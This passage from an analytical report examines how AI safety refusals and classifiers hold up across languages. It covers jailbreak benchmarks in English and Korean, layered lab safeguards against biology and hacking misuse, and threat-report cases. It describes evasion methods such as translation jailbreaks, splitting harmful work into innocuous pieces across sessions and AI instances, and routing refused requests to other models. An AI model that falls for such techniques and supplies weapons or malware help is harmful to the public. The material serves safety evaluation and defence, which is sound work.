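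In this earlier account, the rate of unsafe answers rose by 20 to 25 percentage points for the most affected models, and by less than 6 points for models that were already unsafe in every language. A small gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safe, and a developer could close the gap completely by making the model less safe in English.

Bypasses were concentrated in certain language families, and the pattern was broadly similar across models. According to Welo Data, the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. The rate of unsafe answers rises by a smaller percentage than the odds do. For example, if the rate were 20% in the Indo-European languages, it would be about 29% to 32% in the other two families.

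Garbled translations may account for some of the shared pattern, since the languages with the most bypasses may also be the ones that machines translate worst. Migone acknowledges this, but found that models differed significantly in which language families had the most bypasses, and that these differences remained after every statistical control. Bad translation is a less convincing explanation for these differences because every model received the same text.

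The study also casts doubt on rankings of models. Migone calculated the bypass rate from the same answers using three methods of conditioning on English safety, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method.

Conditional rates can be unstable in this way because each model may be tested on different requests. Suppose a cautious model refuses 95% of harmful requests in English, including many that are cleverly disguised, while a careless model refuses only the most blatant 60%. If each is then tested on translations of the requests it refused, the careless model gets an easier test and may score better. Testing both models only on requests they both refused in English would remove this advantage, but it would also remove most of the disguised requests.

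Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with overall unsafe rates. When they ranked configurations by estimated robustness instead, 43% moved at least ten places. A buyer or regulator shouldn't conclude much from one model ranking a few places above another in a single study.

### How both findings can be true

A conditional rate counts the requests that become unsafe in translation but ignores any that become safe. Two models can therefore have the same conditional rate and opposite safety gaps, as in this invented example with 1,000 requests each:

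| | Cautious model | Careless model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 900 | 500 |
| Of these, unsafe in translation | 270 | 150 |
| **Conditional rate** | **30%** | **30%** |
| Unsafe in English | 100 | 500 |
| Of these, still unsafe in translation | 60 | 200 |
| **Plain unsafe rate in English** | **10%** | **50%** |
| **Plain unsafe rate in translation** | **33%** | **35%** |

Translation makes the cautious model much less safe and the careless model safer. If either model refuses a request in English, translating the request gives the user a 30% chance of an unsafe answer.

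Something like this happened in the Cantonese part of the institutes' test. The models were about as likely to answer acceptably in English and unacceptably in Cantonese as the other way round. The overall rates of acceptable answers did not differ significantly between the two languages, but someone who looked only at requests handled well in English would still have found failures in Cantonese.

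This doesn't fully reconcile the two studies, because the unsafe rates Zhang and colleagues found are too low. In the family with most of the reversals, 78.0% of English answers were not unsafe, and the highest unsafe rate in a low-resource language was 15.4%. Even if all those unsafe answers had been to requests handled safely in English, the conditional rate would be 15.4 ÷ 78.0, or about 20%, which is still below the lowest mean rate Migone reports.

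The rest of the difference must come from what the researchers tested and how they judged it. Zhang and colleagues included only three low-resource languages, all with many millions of speakers. Migone's 78 languages probably include many with far less available text. The models, requests, translations and judges also differed. The type of request alone can reverse a result. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize* (2025), high-resource languages were safer with ordinary harmful requests but more vulnerable to adversarial ones.

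There is good evidence that English is not always the best-protected language (Zhang and colleagues) and that a request refused in English will not always be refused in other languages (Migone). Neither study shows how large the gap is for today's strongest models, or whether it extends to requests about weapons, which need separate tests.

### Averages and small samples

An average across languages can hide a language where safeguards are much weaker. If nine languages have an unsafe rate of 5% and a tenth has a rate of 60%, the average is 10.5%, which doesn't match the rate in any of them.

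Reporting every language separately solves this problem but requires many more answers. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small test of one open-weight model with 75 requests in each of six languages. None of the English answers was unsafe, compared with 35 of 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 75 English answers, the true English rate could still be as high as about 4%. The other languages had between five and eight unsafe answers each, which is too close to rank them.

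The same paper compares its 9.3% with the well-known 79% for GPT-4 in 2023 and suggests that better training explains the drop. Training probably has improved, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement because the 79% is a combined rate for several languages, while the 9.3% is an average of single-language rates.

Testing many languages to find the weakest can also exaggerate how weak it is. Suppose a model has a true unsafe rate of 10% in each of 78 languages, and a lab tests 75 requests in each. The language with the worst result will probably show a rate of nearly 20% by chance alone. The lab might then pay for safety training in a language no weaker than the others. It would cost much less to retest the languages with the worst results, using new requests and having native speakers read the answers.

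## Tests of weapons and national-security requests in English and Korean

Most multilingual safety tests use requests about everyday crime and toxic language. They are weak evidence about mass harm, because a model could help with car theft in another language and still refuse to help with nerve agents. The most detailed test of severe threats, *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), compared how 14 models handled 1,235 tasks in just two languages, English and Korean. The researchers come from Scale AI, a company that works with AI developers and governments, and from the Korea AI Safety Institute.

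The test includes 389 tasks on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or explosives. The others cover political violence and terrorism (370), crime and fraud (382), and leaks of military or infrastructure information (94). One group of 98 tasks combines cybercrime with scams and privacy violations, so the test provides little evidence about help with advanced hacking.

### Changing the language and the setting separately

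An American request translated into Korean still refers to American places and agencies, while someone in Seoul would probably ask about Korean ones. If a model responds differently to a Korean request about Korean places and agencies than to the American original, the cause could be the language, the setting or both.

To separate the two, the researchers sorted the tasks by whether they mention anything local. The 565 tasks without local references have an English and a Korean version. The other 670 have four versions, with an American and a Korean setting in each language. Native Korean speakers, who weren't allowed to use AI tools, chose a comparable Korean institution or place for each American one, then translated the result back into English to check that the request still meant the same thing.

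Every task pairs a harmful request with a borderline but harmless one on the same topic. The harmful requests are jailbreaks, which disguise what the person wants or give a false reason for wanting it. The researchers took 739 of the pairs from *FORTRESS*, an English benchmark by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), and wrote 496 new ones.

### How the risk score works

Each task comes with up to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains particular harmful content. Korean policy experts gave each kind of content a weight from 1 to 3. In the weapons tasks, for example, naming a dangerous material has a weight of 1, explaining how to obtain it has a weight of 2, and explaining how to turn it into a weapon has a weight of 3. Three AI judges answer every question, and the majority decides. A refusal scores zero. Any other answer scores:

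risk = total weight of the questions answered "yes" ÷ total weight of all the questions

In a hypothetical task with five questions, weighted 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, an answer that gets a "yes" from the judges on one question of weight 3 and one of weight 1 scores (3 + 1) ÷ 10, or 0.4. A model's overall score is its average across the tasks, multiplied by 100. The 14 models' overall scores ranged from 6 to 51.

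Very different answers can get the same total. In the invented task, an answer that met the question of weight 2 and both questions of weight 1 would also score 0.4, although it contained none of the most serious material. Likewise, a model with an overall score of 40 might have answered 40% of the requests completely and refused the rest, which an attacker would much prefer, or it might have partly answered every request.

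### Lower risk in Korean

On the tasks without local references, risk was lower in Korean than in English for 12 of the 14 models. The average drop was 10.2 points. The drop was smaller for weapons (7.9 points, 95% confidence interval 6.4 to 9.3) than for the other three kinds of task (11.2 to 12.9 points).

The setting mattered less. Changing a request's setting from the United States to Korea lowered risk by about 4.5 points on average, and by 5.1 for weapons. In English, the Korean setting lowered risk for all 14 models. Lee and colleagues had expected local details to get past safeguards designed around American threats, so both results surprised them. They cite *CAGE* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) as support for their original expectation, since its prompts adapted to Korea succeeded more often than direct translations. That benchmark used AI-written prompts about a broader range of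 harms.

The drop could also come partly from the judges. On a sample of 97 tasks, the panel's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores for the original English requests, but at only 0.75 for the Korean translations. Across all versions, the panel's score for an answer differed from the human score by an average of 11 points, slightly more than the drop. Random errors of that size mostly cancel out over thousands of answers, but a tendency to miss harmful content in Korean would not. When people scored the answers of five models, risk was lower in Korean for all five, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. The human scores therefore support the direction of the result better than its size.

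Korean can still be useful to an attacker despite its lower average, because the attacker can try both languages. Lee and colleagues examined 1,048 cases in which a model answered a request in one language and refused it in the other. In 336 of them, the model answered only the Korean version.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures this advantage directly, by testing AI agents on illicit tasks over several turns of conversation. One model carried out 59.7% of the tasks in English, but 81.8% in at least one of seven languages. Some of the increase probably comes from having seven tries instead of one.

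### What happens with plain requests

The researchers then removed the disguises and reduced each request to one or two blunt sentences. Compliance fell to an average of 9.6%, and the difference between the languages shrank to 0.9 percentage points, with models complying less in Korean.

That average combines opposite results. The five closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services, complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English. The five open-weight models from outside Korea complied 6.0 points more often in Korean. Of the four Korean models, two complied much less in Korean and two behaved about the same in both languages.

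It would be misleading to set the 0.9 points beside the earlier 10.2, because the first is a difference in compliance and the second a difference in risk scores. Refusals allow a better comparison, since the researchers used the same AI classifier to count them in both experiments:

| Version of the request | Jailbreaks refused, closed models | Jailbreaks refused, open models | Harmless requests refused, closed models | Harmless requests refused, open models |
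|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, original | 61.2% | 23.2% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| Korean, translated | 65.9% | 26.5% | 11.3% | 5.9% |
| English, Korean setting | 63.7% | 25.4% | 10.9% | 6.7% |
| Korean, Korean setting | 68.2% | 29.2% | 14.7% | 7.9% |

(The two versions with a Korean setting exist only for tasks with local references, so the rows don't cover exactly the same requests.)

Closed models answered requests with jailbreaks 4.7 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, and the difference was almost the same for plain requests. Open models answered requests with jailbreaks 3.3 points less often in Korean, but answered plain requests 6.0 points more often.

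The open models' result resembles the familiar safety gap, but an attacker has little reason to switch languages. Those models answered about 77% of the English jailbreaks, so someone who wants their help gains far more by using a jailbreak in English than by asking plainly in Korean. The 6-point difference matters more for ordinary Korean speakers who ask blunt questions.

### Two explanations for the drop

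Lee and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that the jailbreaks work best in the language they were developed in. Skilled testers had refined the prompts over many attempts against leading, mostly American models. A good translation can keep a prompt's meaning but lose the wording or pacing that made it work. The results for the open models fit this explanation well, because switching to Korean reduced their compliance only when the requests contained jailbreaks.

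If this is right, part of the 10-point drop occurs because English attacks work less well once translated, and the drop overstates how well the models are protected against someone who develops an attack in Korean from the start. A fairer test would give two equally skilled teams, one working in each language, the same number of hours and compare how much harmful material each obtained.

The second hypothesis is that models treat Korean itself as a sign of risk and become more cautious. This fits the closed models, which complied less in Korean with or without a jailbreak. They also refused 11.3% of harmless requests in Korean, compared with 7.0% in English. For open models the increase was smaller, from 4.6% in English to 5.9% in Korean. Some of the apparent safety in Korean therefore reflects a caution that also makes models more likely to refuse legitimate questions, such as a safety officer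 asking about chemical storage.

Extra refusals can't explain the whole drop. Lee and colleagues recalculated the drop using only answers that weren't refusals, and it still averaged 9.9 points. Even when models engaged with a harmful request in Korean, they supplied less of the harmful content on the judges' list.

This could mean that the models held back dangerous details, or that they gave poorer answers in Korean. The length of the answers doesn't show which explanation is right. The Korean answers had fewer than half as many characters as the English ones, but Korean fits more into each character, and the Korean answers were longer when measured in tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Testing the same models on harmless technical questions of similar difficulty would help. If their Korean answers lacked detail to the same degree there, the drop would reflect ability more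 than safety.

### From compliance to usable help

Even a high risk score doesn't show that an answer would help someone build a weapon. The questions concern what an answer contains, and nobody follows the instructions to see if they work. For leaks of military information, Lee and colleagues couldn't verify every detail, so they scored answers only on whether they appeared to reveal sensitive ones. A model that invented the layout of a military base could therefore score as high as one that revealed the real layout.

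Compliance is an even weaker measure because, in the experiment with plain requests, the classifier counted a response as compliant if it addressed the question at all, even in general terms and with warnings. A model can therefore comply more often in one language but give an attacker less usable help in it. For example, a model might answer 20 of 100 weapons requests in English and 30 in Korean. If experts found 40% of the English answers complete and correct but only 10% of the Korean ones, an attacker would get eight usable answers in English and three in Korean.

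According to *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, many of GPT-4's harmful answers in low-resource languages in 2023 were coherent and on topic, but less detailed than those from an English jailbreak. Answers in these languages were also more often repetitive, nonsensical or based on a misunderstanding. In one case, GPT-4 mistook a request for a computer script for a request for a theatre script.

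*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) presents a benchmark built to deal with this problem. The benchmark's requests call for specific information, and an automated judge scores how useful each answer is.

Poor answers may not remain much of an obstacle to misuse. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) found that larger models lost about as much accuracy to jailbreaks as smaller ones. But Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested newer Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) and found that the loss shrank as models improved. Across 28 jailbreaks and five sets of science questions, the weakest model lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy and the strongest lost 7.7%. None of the jailbreaks was a plain translation, so applying this result to other languages is an inference, though a plausible one.

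A correct answer may still give an attacker nothing they couldn't find elsewhere. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), from Amazon's responsible AI team, reports that the model gave expert-level instructions in all four weapons fields but materially increased what non-experts could do in only one. A test based only on the content of the answers would have flagged all four.

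### Beyond Korean

Korean is a relatively easy language for models. It has far more digital text than Javanese or Hausa, and several Korean companies train their own models, so good results in Korean are weak evidence about languages with little text. When Lee and colleagues gave 13 models general harmful requests, the average unsafe rate was only slightly higher in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones (24.5% against 22.2%), but those requests weren't designed to test help with weapons.

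OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the models tested in *ROK-FORTRESS* with more capable versions, which may respond differently to Korean and could give more useful answers when their safeguards fail.

A later weapons test did include a language with less text. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports the developers' pre-release tests of a family of Swiss open-weight models in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. The developers chose Serbian as their low-resource language, although Nikolić and colleagues class it as medium-resource. They imagined a moderately skilled attacker trying to make a weapon at home. They left out the production of biological and nuclear weapons because it requires special equipment or materials that are hard to obtain.

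The models refused less often in Serbian. To find out whether that mattered, the testers examined copies of the models with their refusals removed. These copies produced realistic-looking recipes, but none the testers examined was enough to make a weapon at home or went beyond what was already on the web. The testers concluded that the language differences were no reason to delay the release.

This is the right order of questions for an open-weight model, because if a version that never refuses can't give useful help, weaker refusals in Serbian won't let users get it either. But this conclusion applies only to models of about this ability. The same gap would be much more serious in a model that could guide someone through the hard parts of making a weapon. *Apertus 1.5* gives no refusal rates by language for the weapons tests, so outsiders can't judge how large the gap was.

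For hacking, the developers relied on Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, an outside security firm, which found the models of limited use to attackers and well behind other common open-weight models. The published summary doesn't give results by language, so readers can't tell from it whether an attacker would do better or worse outside English.

The developers found a clearer problem in tests of health advice, where the models consistently warned users about harmful advice in the other four languages but not in Serbian.

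## How labs' biology and cyber safeguards cover other languages

The developers of the strongest models guard against biology and hacking misuse with classifiers, account monitoring and access limited to vetted users. These safeguards may stop a request that the model would have answered, so a model can refuse dangerous requests less often in Swahili than in English without being easier to misuse in Swahili. The risk of catastrophic misuse then depends largely on how well the classifiers work in Swahili.

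Suppose a hypothetical model answers 2% of dangerous requests in English and 20% in Swahili. If a classifier blocks 99% of these requests in both languages, 0.02% get an answer in English and 0.2% in Swahili. If the classifier blocks only 70% in Swahili, 6% get an answer there. These figures assume that the model and the classifier fail independently. Phrasing that confuses one may also confuse the other, which would let more requests through.

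Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, shows how much the outer safeguards can block. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in open-source software, Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% of the flaws with its safeguards off and none with the default safeguards on.

### One request through the layers

If someone asks Claude Fable 5.2 in Swahili for help growing a dangerous virus, the first obstacle is a set of safety classifiers. These could fail if their training data included little Swahili.

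If a classifier flags the request, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Opus 5 might also refuse less reliably in Swahili, but any help it gave would come from a weaker model. Anthropic gives Opus 5 nearly the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, so rerouting a biology question doesn't take the user outside the screened system. If the classifiers miss the request, the next defence is Fable's own refusal training, where a safety gap in the model could matter most.

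Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes two-stage screening for hacking requests. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic for cybersecurity content. It passes what it finds to a separate AI classifier, which helps decide whether to block the conversation but never sees requests the probe misses.

Because the model has already processed the text, the probe can detect a hacking request in Swahili if the model represents it much as it would in English. Hacking requests also tend to produce code, which looks much the same whatever language the user writes in. Cyber classifiers may therefore work better in other languages than biology classifiers, which may have only a Swahili description of a laboratory technique to assess. This is an inference from how the systems work, and comparing their results by language would test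 it.

If Fable's classifiers miss a cyber request, an attacker could get much more help with hacking. In one test, models had to turn known crashes in Firefox into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, succeeded in 98.0% of attempts. Opus 4.8, which answers the cyber requests that Fable's classifiers flag, succeeded in 8.8%.

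The difference in biology is harder to judge. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an Anthropic exercise in which teams used the models for research. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

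Monitoring gives the provider more chances to notice a long project, even with a poor classifier. A classifier that flags only one in five dangerous messages in Swahili will still flag at least one of 20 such messages about 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰), if its misses are independent. But a single flag may not be enough for the provider to act, since honest users trigger flags too.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that vetted organisations can skip some of this screening by using Mythos. With fewer classifiers, safety depends more on the model's refusals, so any gap in refusals between languages matters more.

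### Refusal results by language

Anthropic tests its models with single requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. For Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5, the requests cover 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in the same seven languages.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, model alone | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
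|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 97.84% | Not available | 0.06% | Not available |

On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, the model also receives written safety instructions. The rows are not a reliable ranking of the models because Anthropic keeps updating the test. By June, Anthropic's published figure for Mythos Preview had fallen from 97.84% to 95.86%.

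Each rate combines all seven languages, so the rate in any one of them could be higher. Fable 5.1 gave unsafe answers to 0.47% of the harmful requests on claude.ai. If Anthropic used equal numbers of requests in each language and all the unsafe answers were in one language, that language's rate would be about 3.3%. So none of the seven is likely to have a large overall gap on claude.ai.

The model could still have a serious weakness in one subject. Sixteen policy areas in seven languages make 112 combinations. If each had the same number of requests, the model could fail about half the requests in one combination, handle all the others perfectly, and still score 99.53%. That is an extreme case, but a lab worried about biology in Hindi would need to check that combination separately.

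*Section 8* reports minimal differences between the seven languages in how Mythos Preview handles harmful requests, and almost no over-refusal in any of them. This suggests that refusal training now carries over well to widely used languages, at least for ordinary harmful requests in a single message. The seven don't include low-resource languages such as Bengali, Swahili or Javanese.

Longer conversations are harder for Mythos 5.1. Without the safety instructions, it did worse than its predecessor in conversations about biological weapons, although the instructions helped close the gap. Anthropic doesn't say which languages these conversations were in.

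xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card*, an older document from August 2025, has similar limits. xAI wrote harmful requests and translated them, producing thousands across English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. Grok 4 answered so few that the rate rounded to zero, and it answered at most about 1% when testers added jailbreaks. These rates also combine the languages.

xAI put filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products, but relied on refusals for hacking, because it judged that models were still much weaker at hacking than human professionals. With that arrangement, poor refusals in another language would have directly weakened the defence against hacking, while a request about a biological weapon would still have had to pass a filter. xAI gave no separate results for the filters, in English or any other language.

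Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also described several layers of safeguards: training the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, adding protections against misuse, and monitoring for activity that might be unauthorised. It planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers first. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human testers. This overall improvement could be large in English and absent in Swahili, so results for each language are still needed.

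### Testing the classifiers themselves

Anthropic ran its seven-language tests without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its products, so the results don't show how well those safeguards, which do the most to block dangerous biology and hacking requests, work in those languages.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers reached the top of the scale for recall, the share of harmful examples that they flag. But it doesn't break this result down by language, so readers can't tell whether the classifiers work that well in every language, or even whether the test included any language besides English.

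Outside testers found the cyber safeguards strong too. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing them and sent more than 6,500 requests, but didn't get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek information on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, which could serve either attack or defence. The attacker got useful information on two of the 200, both dual-use. Anthropic doesn't name the languages in its descriptions of these tests either.

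Gray Swan's test would be fairly easy to repeat in other languages because the questions are fixed. A few hundred questions could be enough to show that a classifier rarely misses harmful requests. If it flags all of 300 harmful requests in Swahili, its true miss rate on requests of that kind is probably below 1%. As in tests of refusals, the tester would also need harmless questions, and translations checked by native speakers.

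In October 2025, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight safety classifier, more indirectly, using general-knowledge questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. A low score would suggest that the classifier understands a language poorly and is therefore unlikely to judge requests in it well. But a good score doesn't show that it can recognise a disguised request for a weapon in that language.

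OpenAI also says it uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what its internal version, Safety Reasoner, examines. As with Anthropic's probe, anything the first stage misses in Swahili may never reach the model that could have caught it. A lab would therefore need to test every stage in each language, not just the most capable one.

### Fable 5's broad biology block

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. With a block this broad, the wording of a request should matter less. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), tests indicated that Fable 5 could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon. The block frustrated legitimate users, but it let Anthropic release the model while working on a more precise classifier.

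A classifier that blocks almost all biology only needs to recognise that a message is about biology, without distinguishing vaccine research from weapons work. It might do this in Swahili even if it processes the language only roughly, since words such as "virus" and the Latin names of species often remain recognisable in translation.

On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules. In its tests, this reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help more people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and learn biology, and give healthcare professionals more support. Anthropic kept the block on dual-use requests in fields such as virology, toxicology and molecular design.

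Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention languages, so the change's effect on language coverage can only be inferred. A narrower classifier has to make finer distinctions, which may be harder in languages it handles less well. For example, a classifier might score each request for danger from 0 to 100. In English, it gives an everyday health question 20 and a restricted virology request 80, but in Swahili, which it handles less well, it gives the same virology request only 50. If the lab blocks everything above 10, it stops the virology request in both languages, but also the health question. If it raises the cut-off to 60, the health question gets through as intended, but so does the Swahili virology request.

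The real change may have been safer than this. Anthropic retrained the classifier as well as narrowing the block, so it may have become better at classifying Swahili if the new data included any. Anthropic also kept a safety margin that blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. A dangerous request would get past the classifier only if it was misclassified as an ordinary question about health or education, and the model could still refuse it.

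The narrowing may also have helped some users less than others. The 85% reduction is an average across Anthropic's products. Blocks could have fallen by 90% for nine-tenths of the queries that used to trigger them, and by only 40% for the remaining tenth (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%). If that tenth came mostly from people writing in less common languages, a nurse asking about a blood test in Swahili would still often get the weaker model, while the same question in English would reach Fable.

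Safeguards against chemical weapons may depend more on language coverage than biology safeguards do. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic monitors for chemical risks and uses classifiers to block high-priority weapons content that has no legitimate use. Because these classifiers can't block all of chemistry, they have to identify what a person is requesting in whatever language the person uses.

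## What threat reports show about attackers who do not work in English

Safety tests can show that a model is less well protected in some languages, but not whether anyone planning serious harm exploits that gap. The best public evidence of this comes from threat reports, in which AI labs describe accounts they have banned and what their users were doing. Many of these users were not native English speakers, and some wrote to the model in languages other than English, but that alone doesn't show that a safety gap helped them.

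### What counts as evidence

Threat reports often give an attacker's native language because it helps investigators identify the attacker. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025), a news article about an earlier OpenAI report, mentions Korean-language operators and Russian-language groups that tried to improve malware. These labels don't necessarily show which language the attackers used with ChatGPT.

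Attackers do not always prompt in their own language. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user, probably based in Russia, who produced articles for African news sites. The user prompted mainly in English and sometimes pasted in a manager's instructions in Russian. Other accounts, probably from China, prompted in Chinese for English emails to American officials and analysts. The language of the finished text therefore does not reliably show the language of the prompt.

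A threat report supports the catastrophic-risk case only if it shows that a model gave an attacker help in another language that it would have refused to give in English. The attacker might have switched languages after a refusal, or might always write in Persian and have benefited from weak safeguards without knowing it. Either way, investigators need to know how the model would have responded to the same request in English, because if it would have helped, the gap contributed nothing. Even if it would have refused, the gap adds risk only if it was the attacker's easiest route to the help.

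### Hacking

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes more than 30 operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They range from a network of fake dating apps to software for missiles. Almost all the misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos.

The most extensive hacking case involved a Russian speaker whose activity matches that of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state espionage group. The operator used Claude to find targets, run phishing campaigns, sort stolen data and rebuild malware whenever security software detected it. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Microsoft had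 already described one part of the campaign, which reached victims through hotel Wi-Fi, in a July report. Anthropic says the operator speaks Russian but does not say which language they used with Claude.

Another case involves a French-speaking data thief, a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. The thief downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for access credentials that developers had left in the code. Those credentials, along with others taken from software developers' accounts, enabled most of the thief's confirmed break-ins. Claude sped up the wider group's scanning and intrusions, and the thief also used AI access stolen from a victim to continue building a shop for stolen payment cards. Again, the report identifies the thief's language but not the language of the prompts.

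The same is true of a Chinese-speaking group in Hunan and a French-speaking activist who worked alone. The group included two undergraduates, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment in a month that were previously unknown. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 political and related organisations.

In one hacking case where the language is reported, an actor linked to Iran used Claude in several Persian-language sessions to make malware harder to recognise. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude would have refused the same work in English, or whether the disguised malware was ever used. The case gives some reason to test safeguards in Persian, but it isn't evidence that Persian made the work easier.

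Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious direct requests from a different Iranian actor, but its safeguards were less consistent when the actor divided the work into small, harmless-looking pieces. If we had only the completed malware to go on, dividing the work could explain the result as well as the actor's language could.

If AI supplies the skill that attackers used to need, as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* suggests, more attackers may be people who never learned English for technical work. That could weaken the premise that capable attackers read English. The report doesn't describe how well anyone reads English, so none of its hacking cases shows this happening.

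### Weapons software

Four of the cases involve people who used Claude to develop software for conventional weapons:

| Case | Language evidence | What Claude contributed | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell in northern Yemen, guided rocket and missiles | None | Guidance and control software, in place of human engineers | A test firing of a guided rocket, which apparently failed |
| China-based actor, defence against torpedoes | Documents in Chinese | A specification, a proposal of more than 200 pages and parts of the control software | Design and proposal |
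| Russia-based freelancers, swarm of attack drones | None | Software for coordination, target selection and final guidance | Tests in simulation, with code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| China-based actor, electronic warfare | Software and instructions in Chinese | About 16 modules for analysing and jamming radar and suppressing air defences | Twelve versions, with default targets in Taiwan added partway through |

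In both Chinese cases, the evidence about language concerns Claude's output. A Chinese manufacturer or research institute needs documents in Chinese, whatever language its staff use for prompts. Anthropic also describes a Russian buyer who tried to obtain goods despite European export controls and had Claude draft enquiries in English, Chinese or Russian, depending on which language the recipient was likely to read. A sixth actor, in China, used Claude to collect public information about directed-energy weapons and write briefings in Chinese for senior officials.

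The Yemen case is the most informative about safeguards, which blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. The cell hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so no single session revealed the whole purpose. It also assigned separate Claude instances to write code, do research and review the results. Within hours of the failed test, its members returned to ask Claude what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

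These people already had weapons hardware and some expertise, and used Claude mainly in place of software engineers. Most of the projects would not amount to catastrophic misuse even if they succeeded. The closest is probably another of the Yemen cell's programmes, one for a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km.

### Biology

The five biology cases are closer to the kind of misuse that could kill very large numbers of people. Anthropic withholds the names of the countries and institutions involved, and doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It doesn't say which language the scientists used in any of the cases, so readers can't tell whether the safeguards were handling requests in English or another language.

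In the first case, someone sought help with a grant application for research that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, better at spreading and at evading immunity. A military research institute was to do the work. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked every exchange about the application. The request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models, and the platform's developer had set it up so that a rival company's model would receive the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit write-ups that presented the changes to the virus as losses of function.

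In another case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages working with Claude on how bird flu adapts to mammals, including study design, data analysis and writing. Classifiers on the stronger models kept the project on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judges that these models provided limited, mostly clerical uplift. The plan was at an early stage, although the research group probably had physical samples of the virus.

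The remaining cases met much less resistance. A reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Another researcher built a catalogue of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones. The declared goal was painkillers, although some of the toxins cause paralysis. In the fifth case, a user redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The classifier largely allowed the toxin work because it is meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons, not experts from designing new molecules with possible medical uses.

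In the poxvirus and toxin cases, the classifier's rules permitted the work, and there is no sign that they would have forbidden it in English, so Claude probably helped because of the subject matter rather than the language. In the chikungunya and bird flu cases, the classifiers blocked the most dangerous requests, and the people involved turned to a rival company's model or to older Claude models. If those researchers were writing in a language other than English, the blocks would be evidence that the classifier works in that language. Reports that name the language in such cases would therefore help measure where safeguards succeed as well as where they fail.

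### Cases in which language came closest to being the means

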